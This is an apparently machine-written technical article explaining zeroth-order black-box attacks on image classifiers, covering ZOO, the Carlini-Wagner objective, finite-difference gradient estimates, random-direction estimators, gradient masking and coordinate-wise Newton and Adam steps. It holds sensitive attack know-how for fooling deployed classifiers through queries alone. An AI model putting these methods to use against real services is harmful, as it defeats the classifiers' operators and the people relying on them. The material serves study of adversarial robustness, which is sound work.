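# Zeroth-order attacks on image classifiers: gradients from queries, coordinate-wise Newton steps and rough loss surfaces

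## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "the digit 7". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier picks the wrong class. An attacker who has the network's internal weights can calculate how the output responds to each pixel and use this to choose which pixels to change. In a zeroth-order attack, the attacker works without the weights by submitting pictures, reading the scores that come back, and inferring from small differences between scores how to change the pixels. The name comes from optimisation, where a function's value is zeroth-order information and its slope, or gradient, is first-order information.

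ZOO, short for "zeroth order optimization", made this approach well known. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built it from a strong attack that needs the classifier's weights, replacing the two parts that a remote attacker cannot get. Understanding what they replaced requires knowing what a classifier computes and how much of it an outsider can see.

### From pixels to scores

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey picture and three for each pixel of a colour picture, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Papers in this field tend to call each number a pixel, even when it is only one colour channel of a pixel. Inception-v3, a large network for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers as input.

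The network's last layer turns these numbers into one number per class, the logit $Z_k$. Logits can be negative or large. The softmax function then converts them into scores $F_k$ that are positive and add up to 1:

$$F_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

People read the scores as probabilities or confidences. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest score, which is also the class with the largest logit.

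A toy example has a picture of four grey pixels, 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox (all numbers are invented). If the logits are 5, 2 and 1, the scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the classifier answers "cat". Softmax exponentiates the logits, so cat's lead of 3 over dog makes its score about twenty times larger.

Now an attacker changes the first pixel to 0.23 and the second to 0.46, and the logits move to 3, 4 and 1. The scores become 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035, and the answer is "dog". An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, so this one has succeeded. A targeted attack has to reach one class chosen in advance, so an attacker who wanted "fox" would have to keep changing the image. Targeted attacks are harder, and on ImageNet they are often the more informative test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients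 Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not count as a meaningful failure.

### Measuring a small change

Researchers usually measure the change to an image with one of two distances. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the toy picture the changes are 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0, so the L2 distance is 0.05. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, here 0.04.

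The L∞ and L2 distances can differ greatly on a real image. Shifting every one of Inception-v3's 268,203 inputs by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 5.2, while changing a single input from 0 to 1 makes both distances 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither distance models human vision faithfully. Researchers use them because everyone else does, which makes results comparable. Comparing L2 distances still requires care, since some researchers, including Athalye and colleagues, normalise L2 by the number of pixels.

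Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, and the weights have average size $m$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$, while the L∞ distance stays at $\epsilon$ however large the image is. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to work.

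### Levels of access

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence. The attacker can run backpropagation, which computes the slope of the output with respect to every pixel in one backward pass through the network. All other attacks are called "black-box", though the attackers' access varies widely. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by what the classifier returns when the attacker submits an image.

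An interface may return the score of every class, scores for the top few classes only, or just the winning label. Submitting one image and reading the answer counts as one query. Queries may be scarce because services charge for them, limit their rate, or may flag heavy use as suspicious. Some attackers cannot submit anything before the final attempt, a situation that Chen and colleagues call "no-box". Someone who owns a device with an encrypted model inside, however, can query it as often as they like.

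ZOO is a score-based black-box attack that assumes the attacker can see the score of every class. An untargeted attack doesn't need the full list, because its loss uses only the scores of the original class and its strongest rival. A targeted attack needs the target class's score from the first query, and a service that reports only the top five of a thousand classes will probably omit it. Suya and colleagues consider interfaces that return only the top few classes the most likely case for deployed services, but they found only one published attack designed explicitly for them.

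### Attacks that read the gradient, and attacks through a substitute

Three white-box attacks serve as yardsticks for the score-based ones. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes the network's classification loss $L$, which is high when the network is wrong about the true class $y$, and moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises it:

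$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step. In its best-known demonstration, on a photograph of a panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, not their sizes. Chen and colleagues later used this fact to argue that rough slope estimates are good enough for an attacker.

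Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$. After each step it pulls the image back into the permitted region around the original, for instance the set $S$ of all images within L∞ distance $\epsilon$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point in the region and may restart several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their supporting experiments used small images, and there may still be rare points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.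 PGD has nonetheless become the standard test of a defence, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

FGSM and PGD limit how much an image can change, then look for the change within that limit that most increases the classifier's loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and ZOO uses the same formulation.

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can also use a network someone else has trained, or train a substitute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute using only the target's labels. They collected a small set of images, such as about a hundred handwritten digits, had the target classifier label them, and trained a local network on those labels. They then shifted each image in a direction that strongly affected the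 substitute's output, had the target label the new images, and trained again. The set doubles each round, so a hundred images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Finally, they ran a white-box attack such as FGSM on the substitute and sent the resulting images to the target. This relies on transferability, which means that images that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task.

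An attacker who trains a substitute queries the target only during training and can then make any number of adversarial images, whereas ZOO needs new queries for each image. However, some images that fool the substitute don't fool the target. Chen and colleagues designed ZOO to avoid this loss in transfer by attacking the target directly.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective and ZOO's version of it

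Write $x_0$ for the original image and $t$ for the target class. The L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the image $x$, with all pixels between 0 and 1, that minimises

$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x,t)$$

where

$$f(x,t)=\max\left\{\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x)-Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\right\}$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second is the attack loss, a hinge loss that measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0$, any lead is enough. A larger $\kappa$ requires the network to misclassify the image more confidently, which helps when the image has to transfer to another network.

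The constant $c$ sets the weight of the attack loss relative to the distance. In the toy picture, with "dog" as the target and $\kappa=0$, the untouched image has distance 0 and attack loss 3, for a total of $3c$. The altered image has squared distance 0.0025 and attack loss 0, for a total of 0.0025. If $c$ is below about 0.0008, the untouched image has the lower total and the attack fails. If $c$ is very large, the attack loss dominates and the search does little to keep the distance small. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still succeeds, rerunning the whole optimisation for each candidate. These repeated runs are practical for an attacker who can use backpropagation.

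A remote attacker can compute the first term, since it involves only their own images. The second needs the logits, which classifiers rarely return. Chen and colleagues replaced them with logarithms of the returned scores:

$$f(x,t)=\max\left\{\max_{i\neq t}\log F_i(x)-\log F_t(x),\; -\kappa\right\}$$

The untargeted version is the logarithm of the original class's score minus the logarithm of the highest score among the other classes, again with a floor at $-\kappa$.

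This looks like an approximation, but for softmax outputs it is exact. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log F_i = Z_i - \log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

and the second term is the same for every class. Subtract one class from another and it cancels:

$$\log F_i-\log F_t = Z_i-Z_t$$

So every difference inside the two hinges is the same for log-probabilities as for logits, and so are the maximum, the floor and the gradient. With the toy scores, log 0.936 − log 0.047 is 3, up to rounding, which is the original gap between the logits of cat and dog. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) spelled out this derivation in the same year as ZOO. An outsider can recover the differences between logits but not the logits themselves, because the cancelled term varies from image to image. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) had to estimate that term for a purpose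 that needed more than the differences.

Chen and colleagues gave a more practical reason for the logarithm. A well-trained network tends to give one class nearly all of the score, and the logarithm reduces this dominance while preserving the order of the classes. In a second invented example, cat, dog and fox have logits 12, 2 and 1, and a change to the image raises dog to 4. The difference between the raw scores of cat and dog falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9993, while the difference between their logarithms falls from 10 to 8. An attacker who judges progress from the returned numbers would find the change much easier to see in the logarithms.

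Carlini and Wagner had found the same problem in the white-box setting when they compared seven candidate losses. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, the hinge on raw probabilities succeeded 44 per cent of the time under one set-up, and the hinge on logits succeeded every time. They attributed the weakness of probability-based losses to their slopes, which can be around a millionth near the original image and around a half near the class boundary, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole path between them.

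The equality fails if a service scores each label independently, without softmax, because the terms no longer cancel. Rounding can also break it. In the second example, dog starts with a score of 0.000045, which a service reporting four decimals would round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. When the service returns full-precision softmax scores, ZOO minimises the same function as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it lacks the exact gradient and estimates it by finite differences, using loss values at nearby images.

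### Gradient masking

Researchers mostly measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting the images on which the attack fails. This count is an upper bound on the true robustness, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that lies near the image.

The second case is called gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They objected that such defences hide the directions in which the model is sensitive without removing them, and that an attacker can find them by other means, such as a substitute model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses a more general definition, in which the gradient at an image does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.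 Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on ballots that became so confident that their two scores were exactly 1 and 0. Backpropagation then returned gradients of zero, which made the models look far more robust than they were.

Such mistakes have been common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all claiming robustness against white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They also listed signs of the problem: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or allowing larger perturbations doesn't raise the success rate. The sign most relevant to ZOO is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. An attacker with access to the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does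 better, the white-box attack was a poor one and the measured robustness is too high.

These symptoms can indicate gradient masking, but their absence does not prove that a model is free of it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes the checklist despite masking its gradients. One more direct check is to replace the gradient with random noise. When *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for one image-compression defence, the attack worked about as well as before, which suggests the original gradient had given the attacker almost no useful information. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, still lists masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure that covers both deterministic and randomised models.

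A score-based attacker can get around some kinds of masking but not others. If a defence inserts a step that backpropagation cannot pass through, an attacker who never runs backpropagation may be unaffected. But if the loss is flat or jagged around the image, the returned scores are too, and the differences between them will be near zero or erratic.

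## Theory: estimating a gradient from loss values

A score-based attacker estimates the slope of the attack loss with respect to one pixel by dividing the change in the loss by the change in the pixel. The accuracy of this finite difference depends on how far the pixel moves and how precisely the computer stores the loss. The number of queries needed to estimate the whole gradient depends on how many pixels the image has.

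### The slope at one pixel

Let $f(x)$ be the loss of image $x$, and let $e_i$ be an image that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Then $x+he_i$ is the original image with pixel $i$ raised by the difference step $h$. If the loss is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives its value at the raised and lowered images:

$$f(x\pm he_i)=f(x)\pm hf'+\frac{h^2}{2}f''\pm\frac{h^3}{6}f'''+\dots$$

The primes stand for derivatives with respect to pixel $i$ alone. The attacker wants $f'$. The obvious way to get it is the one-sided difference, which compares the raised image with the original:

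$$\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h}=f'+\frac{h}{2}f''+\dots$$

The error here is proportional to $h$. The symmetric difference compares the raised image with the lowered one. Subtracting one expansion from the other removes $f(x)$ and the $f''$ term, which are the same in both:

$$\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}=f'+\frac{h^2}{6}f'''+\dots$$

The error of the symmetric difference is proportional to $h^2$, so a step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller. Numerical analysts call this truncation error because it comes from cutting off the Taylor series. Chen and colleagues use the symmetric difference in ZOO, with $h=0.0001$ in every experiment.

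A one-variable example shows the gap between the two formulas. Take $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=0.5$, where the true slope is 0.75.

| Step $h$ | Symmetric estimate | Error | One-sided estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.7501 | 0.0001 | 0.7651 | 0.0151 |
| 0.001 | 0.750001 | 0.000001 | 0.751501 | 0.001501 |

For this function $f'''=6$, so the symmetric error is exactly $h^2$. The one-sided error is about $1.5h$, since $f''=3$.

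### Rounding error and the best step

If the computer rounds the loss, a very small $h$ can give a poor estimate of the slope, even though the table suggests making $h$ as small as possible. Suppose the attacker sees $x^3$ to only four decimals. With $h=0.0001$, the two values are 0.1251 and 0.1249, and the estimated slope is 1 instead of 0.75. With $h=0.00001$, both values round to 0.1250, and the estimated slope is 0.

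Suppose rounding can shift each loss value by up to $r$. The difference between two values can then be wrong by up to $2r$, and dividing by $2h$ leaves an error of up to $r/h$ in the slope. This error grows as the step $h$ shrinks.

Standard 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about $1.19\times10^{-7}$ apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a loss near 1 by up to $6\times10^{-8}$. With ZOO's step of 0.0001, the estimated slope can therefore be wrong by about 0.0006. This figure is calculated from the number format, not measured. The worst-case error is at least this large, because the calculation assumes that the network computes its scores perfectly and rounds only the final loss, while real networks round at every layer. The truncation error at the same step is only $1.7\times10^{-9}$ times $f'''$, so the rounding error is far larger unless the third derivative is enormous.

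Rounding is another reason to avoid losses built on raw probabilities, whose slopes are around a millionth near the original image. Moving a pixel from $x-h$ to $x+h$ would change such a loss by about $2\times10^{-10}$, too little to register in a 32-bit number near 1.

The best step balances the two errors. If $|f'''|$ is at most $M$, the total error is at most

$$E(h)=\frac{Mh^2}{6}+\frac{r}{h}$$

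Setting the derivative of $E$ to zero gives $Mh/3=r/h^2$, and so

$$h^*=\left(\frac{3r}{M}\right)^{1/3}$$

*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the same step for any bounded error in the function values, from rounding or elsewhere. With $r=6\times10^{-8}$ and $M=1$, the best step is about 0.0056 and the error bound is about 0.000016, nearly forty times smaller than at ZOO's step of 0.0001. ZOO's step would be the best choice only if $M$ were around 180,000.

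The error bound for the one-sided difference is $Lh/2+2r/h$, where $L$ is the largest value of $|f''|$. This bound is smallest at $h=2\sqrt{r/L}$. With $L=1$, its smallest value is about 0.0005, roughly thirty times the smallest bound for the symmetric difference.

Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off on networks that take two or three numbers as input and learn to solve equations from physics, not on classifiers. When they plotted the error of the symmetric difference against the step in 32-bit arithmetic, the curve was V-shaped, with rounding error dominating at small steps and truncation error at large ones. In three number formats, the best step scaled with the cube root of the format's precision, as the formula predicts. In BF16, a 16-bit format popular in deep learning, the best step was about 0.3, comparable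 to the whole range of the inputs, and they dropped the format as unusable. An attacker would have a similar problem with a BF16 loss just above 1, where adjacent numbers are 0.0078 apart, because the smallest non-zero slope they could measure with $h=0.0001$ is 39.

The formula for $h^*$ requires $M$, which a black-box attacker does not know. Mikulski and Uhl tune their step by trying fifty candidates and comparing each resulting estimate with the exact derivative, which an attacker does not have either. Adaptive methods need only function values. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) adjusts the step by bisection until truncation and measurement error balance, and an older rule by Curtis and Reid uses the ratio of the two estimated errors. But every trial step requires queries, and Chen and colleagues kept one step size throughout.

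The computer also rounds the pixels, as *Tools for Scientific Computing* (2021) points out, so the two test images are not exactly $2h$ apart. The error is small at $h=0.0001$, at most about 0.03 per cent of the distance for a pixel between 0.5 and 1.

### The cost of a full gradient

The symmetric difference needs two queries for each input, so estimating one gradient for Inception-v3, which has 268,203 inputs, takes 536,406 queries. One-sided differences can reuse the loss of the original image, so they need only 268,204, the figure Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) give for the basic attack in *Prior Convictions*. Even a 64 × 64 colour image takes 24,576 queries with symmetric differences.

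According to Chen and colleagues, one evaluation of a model as large as Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 10 milliseconds per evaluation, estimating one gradient would take about an hour and a half. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, quote a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image classifier. At that rate, one gradient would cost nearly $1,300, and an iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

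ZOO therefore doesn't wait for the whole gradient. It uses stochastic coordinate descent, which picks a pixel at random, estimates its slope $\hat g_i$ with two queries, and changes the pixel immediately before picking another. The simplest version of the change is

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\,\hat g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the update size. Chen and colleagues got much better results from the Adam rule, which keeps running averages of each pixel's slope and squared slope, and they also tried Newton steps, which use the curvature as well.

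Measuring one pixel at a time would leave most of a graphics processor idle, so Chen and colleagues' implementation measures 128 pixels together and then updates all 128. Estimating the slopes for one batch takes 256 queries. The number of queries needed for a single full gradient is enough for about 2,095 batch updates, each starting from an image that already contains the earlier changes. Chen and colleagues liken this to training a network on small subsets of the data, where frequent updates from partial information work better than one perfect update.

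Coordinate descent needs fewer queries than full gradient descent when the slopes change along the way, or when the label flips before the attacker has visited every pixel. If the loss were linear, the slopes would never change, and going through all the pixels batch by batch would take as many queries as one full gradient step and end at the same image. Coordinate descent also lets the attacker choose which pixels to try first. On large images, ZOO samples more often from the regions where pixels have already changed most.

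### Moving all pixels at once

A coordinate difference spends two queries on one pixel. A random-direction estimator spends them on a direction in which every pixel moves. Let $u$ be a random image whose $n$ entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $g$ be the true gradient. The symmetric difference along $u$ approximates $u\cdot g$, the slope of the loss in that direction. Multiplying this number by $u$ turns it back into an image-sized estimate, and the attacker averages over $q$ directions:

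$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+hu_j)-f(x-hu_j)}{2h}\,u_j$$

This takes $2q$ queries however many pixels there are. To see why it gives the right answer on average, look at entry $i$ of $(u\cdot g)u$:

$$u_i^2g_i+\sum_{k\ne i}u_iu_kg_k$$

The average of $u_i^2$ is 1 and the average of $u_iu_k$ is 0, so only $g_i$ survives.

If the loss has true gradient $(2,-1)$ with respect to two pixels, its slope along the direction $(1,1)$ is 1, and the estimate, slope times direction, is $(1,1)$. Along $(1,-1)$ the slope is 3, and the estimate is $(3,-3)$. Both estimates are poor, but their average is exactly $(2,-1)$.

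Attackers mostly use two versions of this estimator. NES (natural evolution strategies) draws the entries of $u$ from a Gaussian distribution. Ilyas and colleagues derive it from how the average loss over a Gaussian distribution of images changes as the distribution's mean moves, but they note that the result amounts to finite differences on a random Gaussian basis. In SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) write SPSA with the reciprocals $1/u_i$ in place of the final $u_i$, which is equivalent for ±1 entries. They chose ±1 because Gaussian entries can fall arbitrarily close to zero, where the reciprocal grows without bound.

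In *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, Hayes (2018) ran PGD with both kinds of estimate on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, with the least likely class as the target, and found them about equally effective.

The same experiment shows how much the symmetric form matters when all pixels move. At $h=0.01$, an SPSA direction shifts a 299 × 299 colour image by an L2 distance of 5.2, which is far enough for the loss's curvature to distort a one-sided difference. The symmetric difference cancels this curvature term. Hayes found that the symmetric versions succeeded on every image at steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, while one-sided SPSA succeeded on 9.88, 91.59 and 99.89 per cent of images respectively. Rounding caused no visible trouble even at the smallest step, probably because moving every pixel changes the loss much more than moving one. If all slopes have a similar size,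 the typical change is $\sqrt n$ times larger, or about 518 times for Inception-v3.

### How the error grows with the number of pixels

A linear loss has no truncation error, so any error that remains comes from the random choice of directions. For Gaussian directions, Berahas and colleagues calculate the expected squared error as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2=\frac{n+1}{q}\,\|g\|^2$$

For ±1 directions, the factor is $n-1$ instead of $n+1$. The squared length of $u$ is always $n$, so a single estimate $(u\cdot g)u$ has squared length $n(u\cdot g)^2$, which averages $n\|g\|^2$. Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient leaves a mean squared error of $(n-1)\|g\|^2$, and averaging over $q$ directions divides it by $q$. In the two-pixel example, $n-1=1$ and the gradient $(2,-1)$ has squared length 5, so the formula gives 5, which matches the squared error of each single estimate.

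With 100 directions on Inception-v3, the estimate's error is about 52 times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points almost 89 degrees away from the gradient. Reducing the error to half the gradient's length would take about four directions per pixel, or 2.1 million queries. Coordinate differences give a far more accurate gradient with a quarter as many queries.

Berahas and colleagues simulated a small case with 32 variables, using 10,000 runs for each number of directions. With a single direction, the error was always at least as long as the gradient. With 128 directions, four per variable, the error was less than half the gradient's length in only about half the runs. They proved that the number of directions needed for a given accuracy must grow linearly with $n$, and concluded that random directions have no advantage over ordinary finite differences in standard optimisation methods.

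### Why an inexact gradient can suffice

That conclusion is about estimating the gradient accurately, which an attack doesn't have to do. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so an estimate with the correct signs produces the same adversarial image even if every magnitude is wrong.

An attack can succeed even when many signs in the estimated gradient are wrong. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry took the true gradient signs for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept a random 20 per cent of them, and replaced the rest with random signs. One FGSM step with $\epsilon=0.05$ still made the classifier mislabel more than 60 per cent of the images. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on ImageNet and the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they kept the signs for the 30 per cent of pixels with the largest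 gradient magnitudes, about 70 per cent of images were misclassified on each dataset.

The linear approximation of the loss used by Goodfellow and colleagues explains why this works. Each pixel with the right sign raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the size of its slope, and each pixel with the wrong sign lowers it by the same amount. Signs chosen by coin flip cancel on average, so keeping a random fifth of the true signs and flipping coins for the rest gives a fifth of the full effect. At $\epsilon=0.05$ that equals the effect of an exact FGSM step with $\epsilon=0.01$, which is evidently enough for most images on an undefended network. The cancellation depends on the errors being random. A loss with kinks or plateaus can produce errors that push many pixels the same wrong way, and those would not cancel.

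Rounding errors do limited harm for a similar reason. An error of 0.0006 can reverse the sign of a slope only if the slope is smaller than 0.0006, and a pixel with such a slope contributes little either way. A slope's size also has no effect the first time ZOO-Adam updates a pixel. The running averages then contain only that slope, so its size cancels out and the pixel moves by $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign.

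If only signs matter, an attacker might try to recover them without measuring slopes. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note that $n+1$ queries suffice if the attacker starts from any pattern of signs and flips them one at a time, keeping each flip that helps. They also cite a lower bound of $n/\log_2(n+1)$ queries, about 14,900 for Inception-v3, for recovering all the signs in an idealised case where every query returns the number of wrong signs. A real loss value is less convenient than that count because steep pixels affect it more than flat ones.

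For an estimate that is wrong in both sign and size, *Prior Convictions* proposes measuring quality by the inner product of the true gradient and the estimate, with the estimate scaled to length 1, rather than by the length of the error. This inner product is the rate at which the loss changes as the image moves along the estimate, so even an estimate at 89 degrees to the gradient makes some progress. The paper also proves that NES nearly matches least squares, which is the best estimator when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the gradient and far fewer queries than pixels.

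Whether random directions work better than single pixels then depends on how the attacker measures the change to the image. Suppose the loss is linear, all 268,203 slopes have the same size $s$, and the attacker has 200 queries. With coordinate differences, the attacker learns 100 slopes exactly. Under an L∞ limit of $\epsilon$, moving those 100 pixels improves the loss by $100\,\epsilon s$. With 100 random directions, the estimated sign of each pixel's slope is right only about 50.8 per cent of the time, but the attacker can move every pixel. The small surplus of correct signs improves the loss by about $4{,}100\,\epsilon s$, roughly forty times as much.

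Under an L2 limit the advantage disappears, because moving every pixel uses up the allowed distance faster. By the same calculation, both methods achieve an improvement of about $10s$ per unit of L2 distance. ZOO minimises L2 distance and works pixel by pixel. Ilyas and colleagues work under an L∞ limit, estimate the gradient along random directions, and pass only its sign to PGD.

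## Theory: Newton steps on one pixel at a time

The sign of the slope gives the direction to move a pixel, but the slope alone doesn't determine how far. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, to set the size of the step. ZOO-Newton, one of the two versions of ZOO, estimates each pixel's curvature from almost the same queries as its slope. Below, $f$ is the quantity the attacker minimises, the squared distance plus $c$ times the attack loss.

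### The second difference

Subtracting the loss of the lowered image from the loss of the raised one gives the slope. Adding the two losses cancels the slope and leaves the curvature:

$$f(x+he_i)+f(x-he_i)=2f(x)+h^2f''+\frac{h^4}{12}f''''+\dots$$

Moving $2f(x)$ to the left and dividing by $h^2$ gives the second difference:

$$\frac{f(x+he_i)-2f(x)+f(x-he_i)}{h^2}=f''+\frac{h^2}{12}f''''+\dots$$

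For $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=0.5$ with $h=0.1$, the second-difference estimate of $f''(x)$ is (0.216 − 0.250 + 0.064)/0.01 = 3, which is exact because the fourth derivative of a cubic is zero.

The attacker has already queried the raised and lowered images to estimate the slope at each pixel. Estimating the curvature also requires the loss of the unchanged image $x$, which is the same for every pixel. Chen and colleagues point out that one additional evaluation therefore gives the curvature at every pixel. For Inception-v3, estimating all slopes and curvatures takes 536,407 queries, compared with 536,406 for the slopes alone.

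This count assumes that the image stays fixed during the measurements. ZOO changes the image after each batch of 128 pixels and then needs a new $f(x)$, so a batch takes 257 queries instead of 256. If the attacker updated pixels one at a time, each pixel would take three queries instead of two.

### The Newton step and the two algorithms

Let $g$ be the slope at pixel $i$ and $H$ the curvature. For a small change $\delta$ to that pixel, the loss is roughly a parabola:

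$$f(x+\delta e_i)\approx f(x)+g\,\delta+\tfrac12 H\,\delta^2$$

The slope of this parabola is $g+H\delta$, which is zero at $\delta=-g/H$. With $g=2$ and a curvature of $H=4$, the pixel should move by −0.5. If the curvature were 40, the slope would reach zero in a tenth of the distance, so the pixel should move by only −0.05.

The formula finds the bottom of the parabola only if $H$ is positive. If $H$ is negative, the parabola opens downwards and $-g/H$ is its top. With a slope of 2 and a curvature of −4, the formula gives +0.5, which moves the pixel uphill. ZOO-Newton therefore checks the sign of the curvature before using it:

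1. Pick a pixel $i$ at random.
2. Estimate its slope $\hat g_i$ and curvature $\hat H_i$ from the three loss values.
3. If $\hat H_i\le 0$, take a plain gradient step, $\delta=-\eta\,\hat g_i$.
4. If $\hat H_i>0$, take a Newton step, $\delta=-\eta\,\hat g_i/\hat H_i$.
5. Add $\delta$ to the pixel and return to step 1.

The published algorithm sets no lower limit on a positive curvature, so a value just above zero can produce a very large step. With $\eta=0.01$ and a slope of 2, a measured curvature of −0.001 moves the pixel by −0.02. A curvature of +0.001 gives a step of −20, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. In tests on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues project pixels back into the permitted range after each update, so this pixel would end up at exactly 0. A practical implementation needs a floor on the curvature or a cap on the step.

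ZOO-Adam picks pixels in the same way but measures only the slope. It keeps three numbers for each pixel: a running average of its slopes $M_i$, a running average of its squared slopes $v_i$, and a count $T_i$ of its updates. On each visit, after raising $T_i$ by one, it computes

$$M_i\leftarrow 0.9\,M_i+0.1\,\hat g_i,\qquad v_i\leftarrow 0.999\,v_i+0.001\,\hat g_i^2$$

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Dividing them by $1-0.9^{T_i}$ and $1-0.999^{T_i}$ corrects this and gives $\hat M_i$ and $\hat v_i$. The pixel then moves by

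$$\delta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat M_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}}$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If a pixel's slope is 2 on the first visit and 1 on the second, it moves by $\eta$ and then by $0.93\,\eta$. Had the slopes been 2,000 and 1,000, it would have moved by the same amounts. Adam thus removes differences in scale between pixels without measuring any curvature.

Adam's running averages cause a problem that ZOO-Newton doesn't have. Once an attack has reached the target class, the attack loss is at its minimum and the attacker only wants to reduce the distance. Chen and colleagues observed that ZOO-Adam still kept pushing the scores further towards the target, and they attributed this to out-of-date averages. A rough calculation supports their explanation. In the largest attack space they used on ImageNet, with 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 variables, a batch of 128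 updates each variable about once every 384 iterations. An old slope takes seven updates, or roughly 2,700 iterations, to lose half its weight in $M_i$. Chen and colleagues reset all the averages at the first success, which reduced the final L2 distance on their test image by about 1.6 per cent.

The lack of such a memory may be one reason for the advice that comes with IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, the code released for the 2017 paper. The advice is that ZOO-Newton is more stable close to the optimum, but ZOO-Adam usually works better once its parameters are tuned.

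### Where curvature helps

Newton steps help most when the loss is much steeper in some pixels than in others. Take a loss with two variables:

$$f(x,y)=50x^2+0.5y^2$$

The slopes are $100x$ and $y$, and the curvatures are 100 and 1. With $\eta=1$, the Newton step for $x$ is $-100x/100=-x$, which takes $x$ straight to zero from any starting point. The step for $y$ is $-y/1=-y$, which does the same for $y$. Finite differences have no truncation error on a quadratic, so an attacker with only loss values could compute the same steps, apart from rounding error.

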